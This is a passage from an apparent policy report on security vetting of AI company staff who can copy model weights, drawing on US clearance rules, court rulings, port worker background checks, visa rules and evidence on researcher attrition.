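Contractors must also have an insider-threat programme that combines information from departments such as security and human resources. The company must inspect its own security at least once a year, and the senior manager must certify in writing that it has done so and fixed any problems it found. This annual inspection and certification is worth copying because an AI company could adopt it without a sponsor or anyone's consent, and it gives one named executive a reason to care whether the vetting backlog is shrinking.

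Continuous vetting is the largest example of new vetting applied to existing staff. The government used to reinvestigate cleared staff about every five years, but now monitors their records continuously. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs. The monitoring produces alerts faster than officials can reliably resolve them. Contractors have complained that they have no dependable timetable for resolving an alert, and that some flagged employees keep working in trusted positions in the meantime. An open alert can also block an employee's transfer to a new project.

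Unresolved alerts are bad for security because someone who may be a risk keeps their current access. They are also bad for staff, because someone who has done nothing wrong can't change jobs and may not know why. Contractors asked DCSA to involve the company's security officer earlier, because officials sometimes try to contact the employee directly without a current address. An AI company can easily reach its own staff, but it could easily end up with the same backlog. Before it switches the monitoring on, it should set a time limit for resolving each alert.

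The government is also enrolling contractors' staff in an FBI service called Rap Back, which sends an alert if someone whose fingerprints are on file is arrested. It is starting with people whose prints have been on file since May 2018, then those with prints on file since June 2010, and finally everyone else. This order is easier because the first two groups don't need new fingerprints, but it isn't based on how much damage each person could do. A company with 150 weight custodians should enroll them first, even if their paperwork is the hardest to complete.

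### Could a clearance protect model weights?

An AI company might want a facility clearance because it comes with investigations that no private employer could run, but the clearance is meant to protect the government's secrets, and most of the company's own secrets fall outside its protection. Thiergart and colleagues list classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legislation among the ways a company might get government help with vetting.

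In the example, the 40 cleared engineers take a copy of the model into a secure room and train it further on secret data. That copy is very well protected, but the original, which can do nearly everything the copy can, is still on the company's ordinary systems, where up to 900 people without clearances can copy it. A spy would have to get into the room to steal the secret data, but not to steal the original model.

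The government can't easily classify model weights that a company trained with its own money. Under the executive order on classified information, it can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and these weights would normally fall outside that. Congress could pass a law restricting them, much as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons data even if a private company developed the data. Until it does, access to the weights isn't access to classified information, so the company can't use it as a reason to request clearances.

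The company also can't use one classified contract to get other people checked. If the contract needs 40 engineers, the company can't add the 150 employees who handle model weights, because the rule against keeping a cache of cleared employees is meant to prevent this. It might have a better case for clearing some of its security team. If agencies share classified threat intelligence with AI companies under the partnerships that the White House offered in June, somebody at each company has to be cleared to receive it. That would justify perhaps a dozen clearances, mostly for people who don't handle weights.

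A defence contractor can also isolate its classified work more easily than an AI company can isolate its weights. An aircraft manufacturer can put a secret project in a separate building without disrupting the engineers who design its passenger jets. Isolating an AI company's weights would split its research department, because much of the research needs direct access to the weights.

The difference is smaller if the company has already cut direct access from 900 people to 150, which makes its work much more like a contractor's secure project. The SL5 draft goes partway towards this model by borrowing the construction standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. However, it makes the company's own chief security officer responsible for approving the rooms, and uses the draft's own level 5 vetting where the government would require a clearance. A company can therefore build such a room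 without a sponsor, but it can't get the government to investigate the people who work there.

Even if the government agreed to vet all 150, the company would lose some of them. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a LawAI report on bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis, notes that many AI experts in America aren't citizens, and that the standards on drug use may disqualify or deter others, particularly in Silicon Valley. About 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end in approval, according to NISPPAC, but employers mostly put forward people they expect to pass. A research team hired without clearances in mind would probably have a lower approval rate, and some of those rejected would be no more likely than their colleagues to steal anything.

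The company would also learn very little from the process. DCSA tells an employer whether it has granted, refused, suspended or revoked a clearance. The security officer may read and use an employee's SF-86 only to check that it is complete, and can't share it within the company. If the government refused a custodian a clearance, her employer might have to decide about her access to the weights without knowing why, as it would under Just Security's proposal. For employees who pass, though, approval from an agency that has searched government records is quite useful, and continuous vetting keeps it fairly up to date.

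The obvious reform would be to let an agency sponsor AI companies to protect their models. The Defense Innovation Unit's scheme is a partial precedent, since it sponsors companies for their technology before they have a major contract. But it still does this so that they can hear classified information, and DCSA would still expect them to keep the number of clearances down. According to ClearanceJobs, an intelligence bill included a provision for an "AI Security Playbook" that would cover the protection of model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions, and would have the Director of National Intelligence consult AI developers. The playbook would only be guidance, though, and wouldn't give any company a sponsor.

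Clearances wouldn't necessarily be quicker than private vetting either. The company in the example could vet its 150 custodians itself in seven and a half months. The government takes about eight months for an average Top Secret case, so it would have to start all 150 at once to finish in about the same time.

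## What happens to staff who refuse, fail or cannot be cleared

If an AI company vets the 150 people who can copy its model weights, a few of them will probably lose that access. One may refuse the check, and an investigator may find something worrying about another. A third may have spent ten years in a country where nobody can confirm what she did, and export law may bar a fourth because of her nationality. Only the investigator's finding is evidence of how someone has behaved, so it would be misleading to say that all of these people failed vetting.

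If the company can't clear an employee, it can keep them in the job with added safeguards (mitigation), move them to a lower access tier, give them different work, put them on paid leave while it decides, or dismiss them. The best choice depends on why it couldn't clear them.

| Problem | Sensible first step | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Explain the check and allow time for advice | Lower tier or other work, and dismissal only if there is none |
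| Adverse finding | Restrict access and hear the person's explanation | Safeguards, a lower tier, or dismissal for serious dishonesty |
| History abroad that nobody can verify | Look for other evidence | Supervised access until a longer record builds up |
| Nationality bar | Apply for a licence | Other work, with no mark on the person's record |

### Refusals, gaps and nationality bars

US government adjudicators normally refuse a clearance to anyone who, without a good reason, won't complete the forms or attend an interview. If they didn't, people with something to hide could decline to answer. But refusing is weak evidence of disloyalty, because a trained spy would probably fill in the form. Someone who refuses may object on principle, as the scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory did, or may not want an employer to know about a violent former husband.

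A company can respond to a refusal by withholding one tier of access and nothing else. An employee who accepts the lighter check for a lower tier can work at that tier. Federal adjudicators can excuse someone who refused on a lawyer's advice and then cooperated fully, so it makes sense to let employees change their minds before a deadline.

Gaps in a person's history are harder to resolve, because she has no accusation to answer. A university in Tehran may ignore a letter from an American company, and phoning her former colleagues there could endanger them. Such gaps could be common. Just Security cites a finding that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China.

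An existing employee has an advantage over an applicant here, because each year in the job adds to the history that the company can verify. Someone who arrived from Tehran six years ago has six years of tax records, addresses and colleagues. The company can also ask for degree certificates and speak to co-authors who have since moved abroad. If that isn't enough, she could work under the two-person rule until her record is long enough. The company should decide in advance how many years of history it requires, or her provisional status could last indefinitely.

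If export rules bar an employee from some work because of her nationality, nothing she says in an interview can change that. The company can apply for an export licence or keep her off only the controlled work. It should record the reason for the restriction separately from its vetting results, so that a manager who reads her file three years later, when she may have a green card, doesn't conclude that she failed a security check.

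### How the US government weighs a finding

The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD-4), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent, have governed US clearance decisions since June 2017. Just Security suggests that AI companies adapt them for their most sensitive jobs.

SEAD-4 lists facts that could disqualify someone, and facts that could outweigh those, under 13 headings: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Under finances, for example, unpaid debts count against a person, but less so if they came from a divorce or a medical emergency and the person has acted responsibly since.

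The adjudicator then has to judge the whole person, using nine factors:

- how serious the conduct was
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in
- how recent and frequent it was
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether they took part voluntarily
- whether they have changed since
- their motive
- whether someone could use it to put pressure on them
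- how likely it is to happen again.

Under the guidelines, adjudicators reach "an overall common sense judgment" without a scoring system, so two careful adjudicators could disagree about the same file.

If the person already holds a clearance, the adjudicator also considers whether they reported the problem themselves, answered questions truthfully, sought help, and have resolved the problem or seem likely to. These criteria suit an AI company's existing staff well because they reward people for coming forward. The adjudicator must also consider whether to suspend access until the case is decided.

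An adjudicator has options between full approval and refusal. The adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning that the person may lose their clearance after another incident. If the concern is serious enough to justify refusal but safeguards could control the risk, the adjudicator can recommend approval with an exception. For a weight custodian, the safeguard might be that she can never approve an operation together with a particular colleague, or that someone reviews her activity logs every week.

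The guidelines also bar adjudicators from holding mental health counselling alone against someone, or from acting on the technical result of a polygraph test without other significant information. A second citizenship doesn't by itself disqualify a US citizen either.

An AI company should be more cautious about copying the rule that any doubt counts against the individual. Most of the people a check flags are loyal, and there is nearly always some doubt about someone with family abroad. If a mistake could put the weights in a foreign government's hands, it may be reasonable to deny custody of them to anyone about whom there is doubt. Applying the rule to every job would remove many good researchers from work where they could do little harm.

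### A researcher with parents in Chengdu

Suppose a researcher named Mei has worked at an AI company since 2022 and is one of its weight custodians. She has a green card and phones her parents, retired schoolteachers in Chengdu, every week. In 2019, as a doctoral student, she earned $18,000 advising a robotics start-up in Shenzhen for four months. When she joined the AI company, a form asked about paid work in the previous five years, and she left the contract out. The company is now vetting its custodians under an adapted version of SEAD-4.

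Her parents raise a concern under SEAD-4's foreign influence guideline, because somebody could use them to put pressure on her. The concern is greater because Chinese intelligence is known to target Americans with access to secrets. She calls her parents every week, so she can't rely on the mitigating condition for casual and infrequent contact. The adjudicator can take into account that they have never worked for the government or in technology, and that she has a husband, a house and twelve years of friendships in California. SEAD-4 treats deep and longstanding ties to the United States as a reason to expect someone to resolve a conflict of interest in the country's favour.

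The contract comes under outside activities and perhaps foreign influence, but it ended seven years ago and the sum was small. The adjudicator would want to know who owned the start-up, what she advised it about, and whether anyone there has been in touch since. Leaving it off the form comes under personal conduct, and may matter more than the contract. Deliberately hiding a relevant fact can disqualify someone, but a prompt, good-faith correction before anyone confronts them is a good defence.

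What she does next could therefore decide the case.

| What happens in 2026 | A reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| She lists the contract on the new form and says she forgot it in 2022 | Full access, with a written warning about disclosure |
| She leaves it out again but corrects the form before her interview | Access under extra supervision, and another check in a year |
| She denies it until the investigator shows her an invoice | Loss of custody, and a move to a lower tier |
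| The start-up was still paying her after 2022 | Immediate suspension of access, and a misconduct investigation |

Her parents are the same in all four rows. If the company would remove her in every case, the interview serves no purpose and the company is in effect applying a rule about relatives in China, which would be hard to defend under discrimination law. Her colleagues would also learn that disclosure doesn't help.

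Someone other than Mei's manager should decide, because a manager might clear her to keep her for the next training run or refuse to out of dislike. The investigator shouldn't decide either, since people who have spent a month looking for problems may overestimate what they have found.

### What courts have said about fairness

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and senior executive at a company that made equipment for the US Navy. In 1953 the government revoked his clearance over alleged communist associations, relying partly on statements by people he never had a chance to question. He lost his job, couldn't find another in his field, and went from earning $18,000 a year to $4,400 as a draughtsman. In Greene v. McElroy (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a system in which people could lose their jobs without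 being able to confront their accusers. The Court didn't decide whether the Constitution forbids such a system.

President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that gave contractors' employees written reasons, a chance to reply and appear in person, and, with some exceptions, a right to cross-examine witnesses.

Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988) limited what a court or tribunal can do after an agency refuses someone a clearance. Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington state, and the Navy kept him off the submarines while it investigated him. It then refused him a clearance because of a past drinking problem and a criminal record that included convictions he hadn't disclosed, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedure, but couldn't decide whether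 refusing the clearance was right. The Court reasoned that the agency responsible for the secrets should predict whether someone will reveal them.

Neither ruling binds a private company that vets its own staff. Egan gives such a company no special protection, so a court hearing a discrimination claim can examine the company's reasons in full. Greene might matter if federal agencies began vetting AI researchers under the June 2026 memorandum and gave companies secret recommendations. A researcher who lost her job could argue that the memorandum authorises "assisting with personnel vetting" but not a system of secret evidence. The government would reply that the company made the decision, but that reply would be weaker if companies always followed the recommendations.

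The most detailed recent ruling on retroactive vetting concerns Lino Di Maria, a sergeant in London's Metropolitan Police who managed a forensics team. He joined the force in 2004 and had passed several rounds of vetting. Over about 15 years, people had made allegations against him, including three rape allegations from two complainants. Investigators had either found no case to answer or not proved the allegations. He denies them, and Personnel Today reports that he has not been charged with an offence. In 2023 the force reviewed his vetting under Operation Assure, a programme to remove officers who could no longer pass it. A detective superintendent who had examined the allegations a year earlier thought the case didn't warrant a referral. The force still withdrew Di Maria's clearance that September, rejected his appeal in February 2024 and put him on paid leave.

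The Met then began proceedings against Di Maria for "gross incompetence". The panel hearing the case had no power to reconsider the vetting decision, and an officer without basic clearance can't do any police work, so dismissal was inevitable. Mrs Justice Lang (2025), in *R (Di Maria) v Met Police and Ors*, ruled that this process was unlawful because incompetence concerns how well someone does a job, and he was able and willing to do his. She accepted that the police would be left with officers they could neither use nor dismiss, and said that the government should fix this with new regulations.

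Lang also set out what a fair review requires when a serving officer could lose the minimum clearance. He must receive detailed written notice of the concerns, with supporting evidence unless it is too sensitive, and a chance to reply. There should generally be a hearing if the facts are in dispute. He can have a lawyer, and can question witnesses if their evidence is likely to be important. These safeguards can catch errors like those in this case, where the vetting officer's report contained at least two factual mistakes that came to light only after Lang asked about its accuracy.

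Under regulations the government introduced in May 2025, police officers who lose their vetting after a fair process automatically lose their jobs, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins legal challenge as part of determined drive for higher standards*. The Home Office's *Statutory guidance* (2025) describes two stages of appeal, to a panel and then to the Police Appeals Tribunal. Forces can use the new process for matters they already knew about, if that would be fair. The process doesn't apply when it is clear from the start that an officer will only drop to a lower level of clearance.

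The police won one point on appeal. Lang had said that a vetting officer should usually disregard an allegation that a misconduct inquiry had rejected. In *R (Lino Di Maria) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), the Court of Appeal overturned that part of her ruling, but the force's decision against Di Maria remained quashed. The judges reasoned that a misconduct panel decides whether something happened, while a vetting officer assesses what might happen. Several unproved allegations can together give reasonable grounds for suspicion, as long as there is some objective evidence and the decision doesn't rest on speculation.

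If three colleagues separately report that a custodian of model weights tried to copy restricted files, the company shouldn't have to prove any one incident before it restricts his access. But people can make false reports, and an unpopular employee may attract several. The evidence needed should therefore rise with the consequences, so that suspicion may be enough to move someone to another access tier but not to dismiss him as a thief.

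An AI company could use the British distinction between a lower clearance and none. When an employee moves down a tier and keeps similar work, a written explanation and a quick review may be enough. If she would lose her job, she should get the fuller procedure. Reassignment is much easier at an AI company than in a police force, because most of the company's jobs don't need custody of the weights. But for someone who has spent ten years studying the internals of large models, losing access to the weights could end her research, and the company should treat that more like a dismissal.

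### Port workers who appealed

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required everyone with unescorted access to secure areas of US ports to hold a new identity card, including many who had worked there for decades. The Transportation Security Administration checked each person's criminal record and immigration status, and usually disqualified anyone with a recent serious conviction. By the national deadline of 15 April 2009, 1,121,461 workers had enrolled, about 93 per cent of those expected, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2009).

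The TSA initially refused almost 54,000 people. *A Scorecard on the Post-9/11 Port Worker Background Checks* (Emsellem, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2009) used the agency's figures to trace what happened to them.

| Response to the first refusal, by mid-2009 | People |
|---|---|
| Appealed because the record was wrong or incomplete | About 27,000 |
| Asked for a waiver despite a correct record | About 4,000 |
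| Never challenged it | 13,148 |

About 7,000 appeals and waiver requests were still undecided. Of the roughly 24,000 decided, the TSA had rejected only 241, or 1 per cent. About 22,000 of the successful requests were appeals, so at least two in five of the initial refusals were based on wrong or incomplete information.

The main cause was that when a worker's FBI file showed an arrest for a disqualifying crime but no outcome, the TSA refused the card and left the worker to obtain the court papers. FBI files often omit what happened after an arrest, and Emsellem and colleagues cite a 2006 government report that found about half the records were incomplete. William Truxton, a clerk on the Philadelphia waterfront for twelve years, was out of work for five months over charges that prosecutors had dropped. By the time he got his card, his family had sold their furniture and received an eviction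 notice.

Emsellem and colleagues worked for an advocacy group that represented some of these workers, so they had a reason to stress the failures. They argue that because so many challenges succeeded, better outreach would probably have reduced the 13,148 refusals that nobody challenged. Challenges to those refusals might have succeeded less often, though, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some of the workers who did not appeal may have given up because they spoke little English, but others may have had convictions that rightly disqualified them.

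The TSA initially refused about 4 per cent of those who enrolled. At the same rate, a company of 3,000 would refuse about 130 people, and more than 50 of those refusals would be based on bad information. AI researchers probably have fewer arrests than dockworkers, but they have more complicated immigration histories. More than 40 per cent of the advocacy group's cases concerned immigration or citizenship. Hector Arana, who had driven lorries at the port of Oakland for over 25 years, was out of work for months after staff at an enrolment centre told him they didn't need to see his green card.

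The TSA also enforced the deadline before it had dealt with the appeals. Among the workers the group helped, those left without a job waited 69 days on average. People who were first refused waited 211 days from their application to get a card. Latino workers waited 243 days and white workers 180. A company can avoid much of this harm by checking an ambiguous record itself before it refuses anyone, and by letting people keep provisional access during an appeal unless the finding is serious. It can also give priority to the cases of people who have lost all their work.

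### Employees on work visas

If Mei had an H-1B visa instead of a green card, losing her job could mean leaving the country. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026) explains that under the current rule, which took effect in January 2017, she could stay for up to 60 days after the job ended, or until her authorised stay expired if that was sooner. The rule doesn't itself allow her to work during this period, and the government can shorten the period in individual cases. The rule also covers several other visas, including the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability.

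On 11 September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed abolishing this grace period. Visa holders would have to leave as soon as their employment ended, according to Reuters' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). The government could consider some of them immediately removable, according to de Guzman's *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (2026). The department says it wants to restore a direct link between a person's immigration status and the job that justified it, according to the official summary in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026).

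Shen, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, replied that a single job loss could split up families and drive skilled people out of the country. The Chamber represents employers who use these visas. The proposal, which wasn't yet in force, had attracted 31,383 comments by the time the consultation closed on 10 November, according to IANS's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026).

If it takes effect, a visa holder who refuses a check will risk far more than a colleague with a US passport, because she could have to leave the country before an appeal begins. The simplest protection is for the company to keep her employed until the appeal is over and then give her 60 days' paid notice, during which another employer could apply to take over her visa. For someone on $400,000 a year, that notice would cost about $66,000 in salary. Giving her real work in a lower tier would be safer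 than putting her on leave, because immigration officials might question whether someone on leave is still doing the job her visa was for. But a large change of duties could require the company to file a new petition, so it should consult an immigration lawyer before moving her.

*Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The figure comes from immigration data, not from Anthropic, and excludes staff on other visas. It also doesn't show how many H-1B holders work there now, because some may have left or become permanent residents.

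Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". In February 2026 the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop restrictions on some military uses. A company in that position might hesitate to give the government detailed files on its foreign staff, even if it wanted help vetting them.

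### When the person under review is a critic

Officials can use old facts in a security file against someone for a new reason. The best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance, relying largely on associations that officials had known about for years. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled that decision and said the process had been flawed.

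Under SEAD-4's personal conduct criteria, an adjudicator can consider disruptive behaviour, a pattern of rule violations and the release of a company's confidential information. All of these might describe a researcher who argues with managers about safety and then talks to a journalist, as well as someone preparing to sell secrets. When OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak inquiry in October 2026, it said that safety concerns weren't the reason, but outsiders have no way to check.

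Lang held that the police mustn't use informal vetting to get round the protections officers have in misconduct proceedings. The Home Office guidance likewise requires a force to deal with a suspected breach of professional standards as a conduct matter first. A similar safeguard at an AI company would send an allegation of leaking to a disciplinary inquiry with its own rules. A manager who couldn't prove the allegation there couldn't then ask the vetting team to withdraw the researcher's access permanently. The company could still restrict the researcher's access during the inquiry.

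A 2012 presidential directive bars US government agencies from using clearance decisions to retaliate against whistleblowers, and an inspector general can investigate complaints. A private company has no inspector general. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects some staff who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. Other staff would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

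A company can make vetting harder to misuse by setting the order of checks in advance, for example by access tier and then at random, so that a manager can't choose whom to examine next. If it also allows checks after a warning sign, someone outside the employee's reporting line should approve each one and record the reason. Adjudicators don't need to see what the employee has posted in internal debates about safety. An outside reviewer could hear appeals and see the evidence that the company can't show the employee.

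Statistics would be of limited help. Suppose 20 of the people checked had raised safety concerns and three of them lost access, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. If raising concerns made no difference, three or more of the 20 would still lose access about 8 per cent of the time, so the reviewer would have to read the individual files.

A company should protect staff who raise safety concerns but still vet them, since a spy could otherwise file a complaint to block later checks. The fairest rule is that raising a concern neither starts nor stops a check, and that the company has to show it would have made the same decision about someone who had kept quiet.

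## How many people leave and what it costs

A company that vets its staff loses the people it removes, and may also lose people who would have passed. Some resign because they find the questions insulting or fear that a mistake on a form will end their careers. Others get a better offer while the vetting is under way.

If a company checks N people and removes a share f of them, and a share q of the rest resign because of the vetting, then:

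departures = N × (f + (1 − f) × q)

q includes only resignations beyond those that would have happened anyway. With 500 people, an f of 1 per cent and a q of 3 per cent, the company removes five people and another 15 resign, so it loses about 20. Most of the loss comes from q, which the company can't know in advance.

No AI company seems to have published how many people left because of vetting. There is also no public count of resignations among the Anthropic staff who lost access to two models under the June 2026 export order. The best evidence on q comes from scientists in government laboratories and universities.

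### Who might leave

People with ties abroad have the most reason to worry about vetting, and they make up most of the field. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers have such ties. The estimate includes Americans with a master's degree from Oxford as well as Chinese citizens on work visas. There seems to be no figure more recent than July 2023, and AI companies don't publish their own.

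The Chinese share is harder to estimate. Among authors at leading AI conferences, the share with a first degree from China rose from 29 to 38 per cent in the five years to 2024, but these authors come from around the world, so the share at American companies could be quite different.

Geraldine Richmond, a former under secretary at the US Energy Department, told senators in February 2025 that about 60 per cent of the scientists and engineers in America with doctorates in computer science and mathematics were born abroad. She also said that 88 per cent of the Chinese citizens who graduate in the United States are still there after five years, and 81 per cent after ten. Her figures appear in the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025).

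These figures imply that about 2.5 per cent of Chinese graduates leave the country each year at first, and under 2 per cent in later years. If vetting drove another 3 per cent abroad in one year, it would more than double the normal rate. But most people who resign from an AI company probably wouldn't go abroad, because they could join a rival nearby.

### Weapons designers and the polygraph

In March 1999 Los Alamos, one of America's nuclear weapons laboratories, dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan whom investigators suspected of spying for China. That August the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, ordered several thousand people at the laboratories to take polygraph tests. More than 300 weapons designers at Los Alamos signed a petition against the order, as Saldarini reported in *DOE lie-detector tests for employees criticized* (1999).

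Congress raised the number of people who would have to take the test to 13,000, but in December Richardson announced that about 800 would be enough, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). In autumn 2000 Congress added up to 5,000 more. The new law let the energy secretary exempt people but forbade him to consider a laboratory's "scientific vitality" in deciding whom to exempt, according to the American Institute of Physics's *New Law Raises Concern About Morale at Weapons Laboratories* (2000). President Clinton signed the law but called the requirements unrealistic and counterproductive.

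Several scientists gave up weapons work at Los Alamos in 1999, according to *Polygraph Bill Raises Concerns* (Hoffman, 2000). But the laboratory's director, John Browne, said in *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (Route Fifty, 2000) that overall attrition hadn't changed appreciably in five years. That measure might not include people who moved to unclassified work within the laboratory, even though the laboratory lost their weapons design skills.

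Turnover at the weapons laboratories had been around 4 per cent a year, but HPCwire (2000) reported double-digit rates, especially in advanced computing and biotechnology. Among scientists in the computing division at Los Alamos, the rate had more than doubled in two years.

This was also the height of the dot-com boom. Browne said that private-sector jobs and cuts to research and travel budgets had mattered as much as security. A spokesperson for Livermore, another weapons laboratory, blamed the budget for resignations there, according to *Scientists Leaving Ignition Facility* (2000). Browne and the spokesperson both had an interest in playing down a security problem, but programmers were leaving many employers for technology companies that year. If turnover in computing rose from 4 to 10 per cent and the polygraph explained all of the increase, q would be 6 per cent, but the polygraph probably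 explained much less.

AI researchers are more like the computing staff than the weapons designers. A bomb designer who objected to the test had to change fields, since no private company designs bombs. An AI researcher can do almost the same work at a rival that doesn't ask about her debts. Unvested shares keep some people from leaving, but a rival that wants to hire someone enough can replace the shares. If every leading laboratory introduced vetting at about the same time, q would probably be lower.

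Not everyone who objects leaves. The scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory went to court to keep their jobs on the old terms.

### Chinese-American scientists after 2018

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, but it mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 of them and charged about two dozen. Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, was among those charged. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later.

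Xie and colleagues counted departures by looking for people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from one abroad. They found 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published version. Departures rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began. Two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong.

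Departures were already rising before 2018, so the initiative can't account for all of the increase. If the 75 per cent compares 2021 with 2018, departures grew by about 7 per cent a year before the initiative and 21 per cent a year after it. Had the earlier trend continued, about 1,800 people would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than did. Some of those 800 may have left because of the pandemic, or because Chinese universities were offering better jobs.

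An earlier version of the study, which used far fewer papers and counted only returns to China, found a weaker change. Among junior scholars in most fields, returns reached four to five times their 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times by 2021. The estimated effect therefore depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of them, 72 per cent didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers warn that its likely biases exaggerate the harm. They also note that very few have returned to China compared with the number who have stayed. An AI company that asked its staff whether they might resign over vetting would probably get an equally alarming answer, and it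 shouldn't use that answer as its q.

Junior academics were more likely than senior ones to consider moving abroad, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in fear, possibly because junior academics have fewer ties to a place. Many AI researchers are early in their careers.

### The bar at three nuclear laboratories

In December 2024 Congress went further than vetting and barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, starting on 15 April 2025. The energy secretary can grant waivers case by case, and the bar doesn't cover people who are also US citizens or permanent residents, according to Ambrose (2024), in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*.

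Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Communication to the LANSCE User Community* told researchers at its neutron science centre that the laboratory would withdraw physical and computer access from previously approved citizens of the four countries.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that nearly 1,000 employees would lose their jobs. The figure comes from the February 2025 hearing, where Richmond said the laboratories would have to fire people and added, "I think it was close to a thousand or something like that." She had just explained that her colleague Jill Hruby, who had overseen the weapons laboratories, knew much more about them.

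The laboratories' directors had given much lower numbers eight days earlier. Los Alamos had about 100 citizens of the four countries, and its director said the number was falling ahead of the deadline. Livermore had about 60 Chinese citizens without green cards (Zhang 2025, *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders*). For the total to reach 1,000, Sandia would have needed more than 800. Richmond may have been thinking of Argonne, which the bar doesn't cover. Its director told the same hearing that Argonne had almost 1,000 foreign nationals.

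There seems to be no public count of how many people eventually lost their jobs. Some of the 160 may have received green cards or waivers, and others may have found work outside the restricted areas. Two Republican senators want to limit Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories more widely, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (IANS, 2026).

Other agencies have acted with less warning. NASA reportedly locked Chinese nationals, including those with US visas, out of its computer systems and meetings on 5 September 2025, according to AIP's *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025). In early 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, limited foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to three years. A science doctorate takes five to seven years, so some students would have to leave before they finished.

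NIST's three-year limit applied to every nationality, but the agency reviewed people from "high risk" countries first. In Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026), an official estimated that NIST had about 500 international guest researchers, at least half of them probably students or postdocs. One scientist said that more than half of the students and postdocs in their group were foreigners making plans to leave. The sources are anonymous, and there seems to be no public figure for how many left. A headcount would also miss the effect on projects. According to the sources, one foreign student was leading a project that nobody else was ready to take over.

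### Is it the vetting or the talk about nationality?

The polygraph petition is the clearest case of people objecting to a check itself. The weapons designers needed US citizenship for their clearances, and the government had already investigated them. They complained that the test had no scientific basis.

The boycott of Los Alamos after Lee's dismissal was mainly about how the government had treated him. According to Iris Chang's history of Chinese Americans, in an excerpt on a Seton Hall University site, no Chinese graduate student applied for the laboratory's top postdoctoral fellowships in February 2000. Before the Lee case, about half of the ten finalists would have been ethnic Chinese. A company that counts only resignations would miss people who decide not to apply, and they could be its largest loss.

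The China Initiative combined several things that people might have feared. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent of those surveyed chose government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 per cent chose anti-Asian hate and violence. They could choose more than one reason, so the answers don't show which mattered more. Being insulted outside work made people more likely to want to leave, but fear of doing research still had an effect after controlling for such insults.

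The government's message on global talent has changed. The 2025 National Security Strategy said that such talent "undercuts American workers", but in August 2026 the White House promised in a science strategy to attract and retain it in fields critical to national security (Graham, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, 2026). An AI company has little control over what politicians say, but it does control its own announcement. It can tell staff that everyone who can copy the model weights will have the same check, or it can explain the check by talking about China.

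The two reactions would be hard to tell apart from one company's resignations. Suppose 350 of the 500 people have ties abroad, and 15 per cent of all staff leave in a normal year. If vetting adds 4 percentage points to that rate among those with foreign ties and one point among the rest, the company would lose 19 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second. That 3-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 4 points, so it could easily be chance.

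### Lost time among those who stay

Researchers who study dangerous pathogens faced new security laws in 2001 and 2002, after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. The laws required background checks for people who worked with listed pathogens and set rules on storage, transport and record-keeping.

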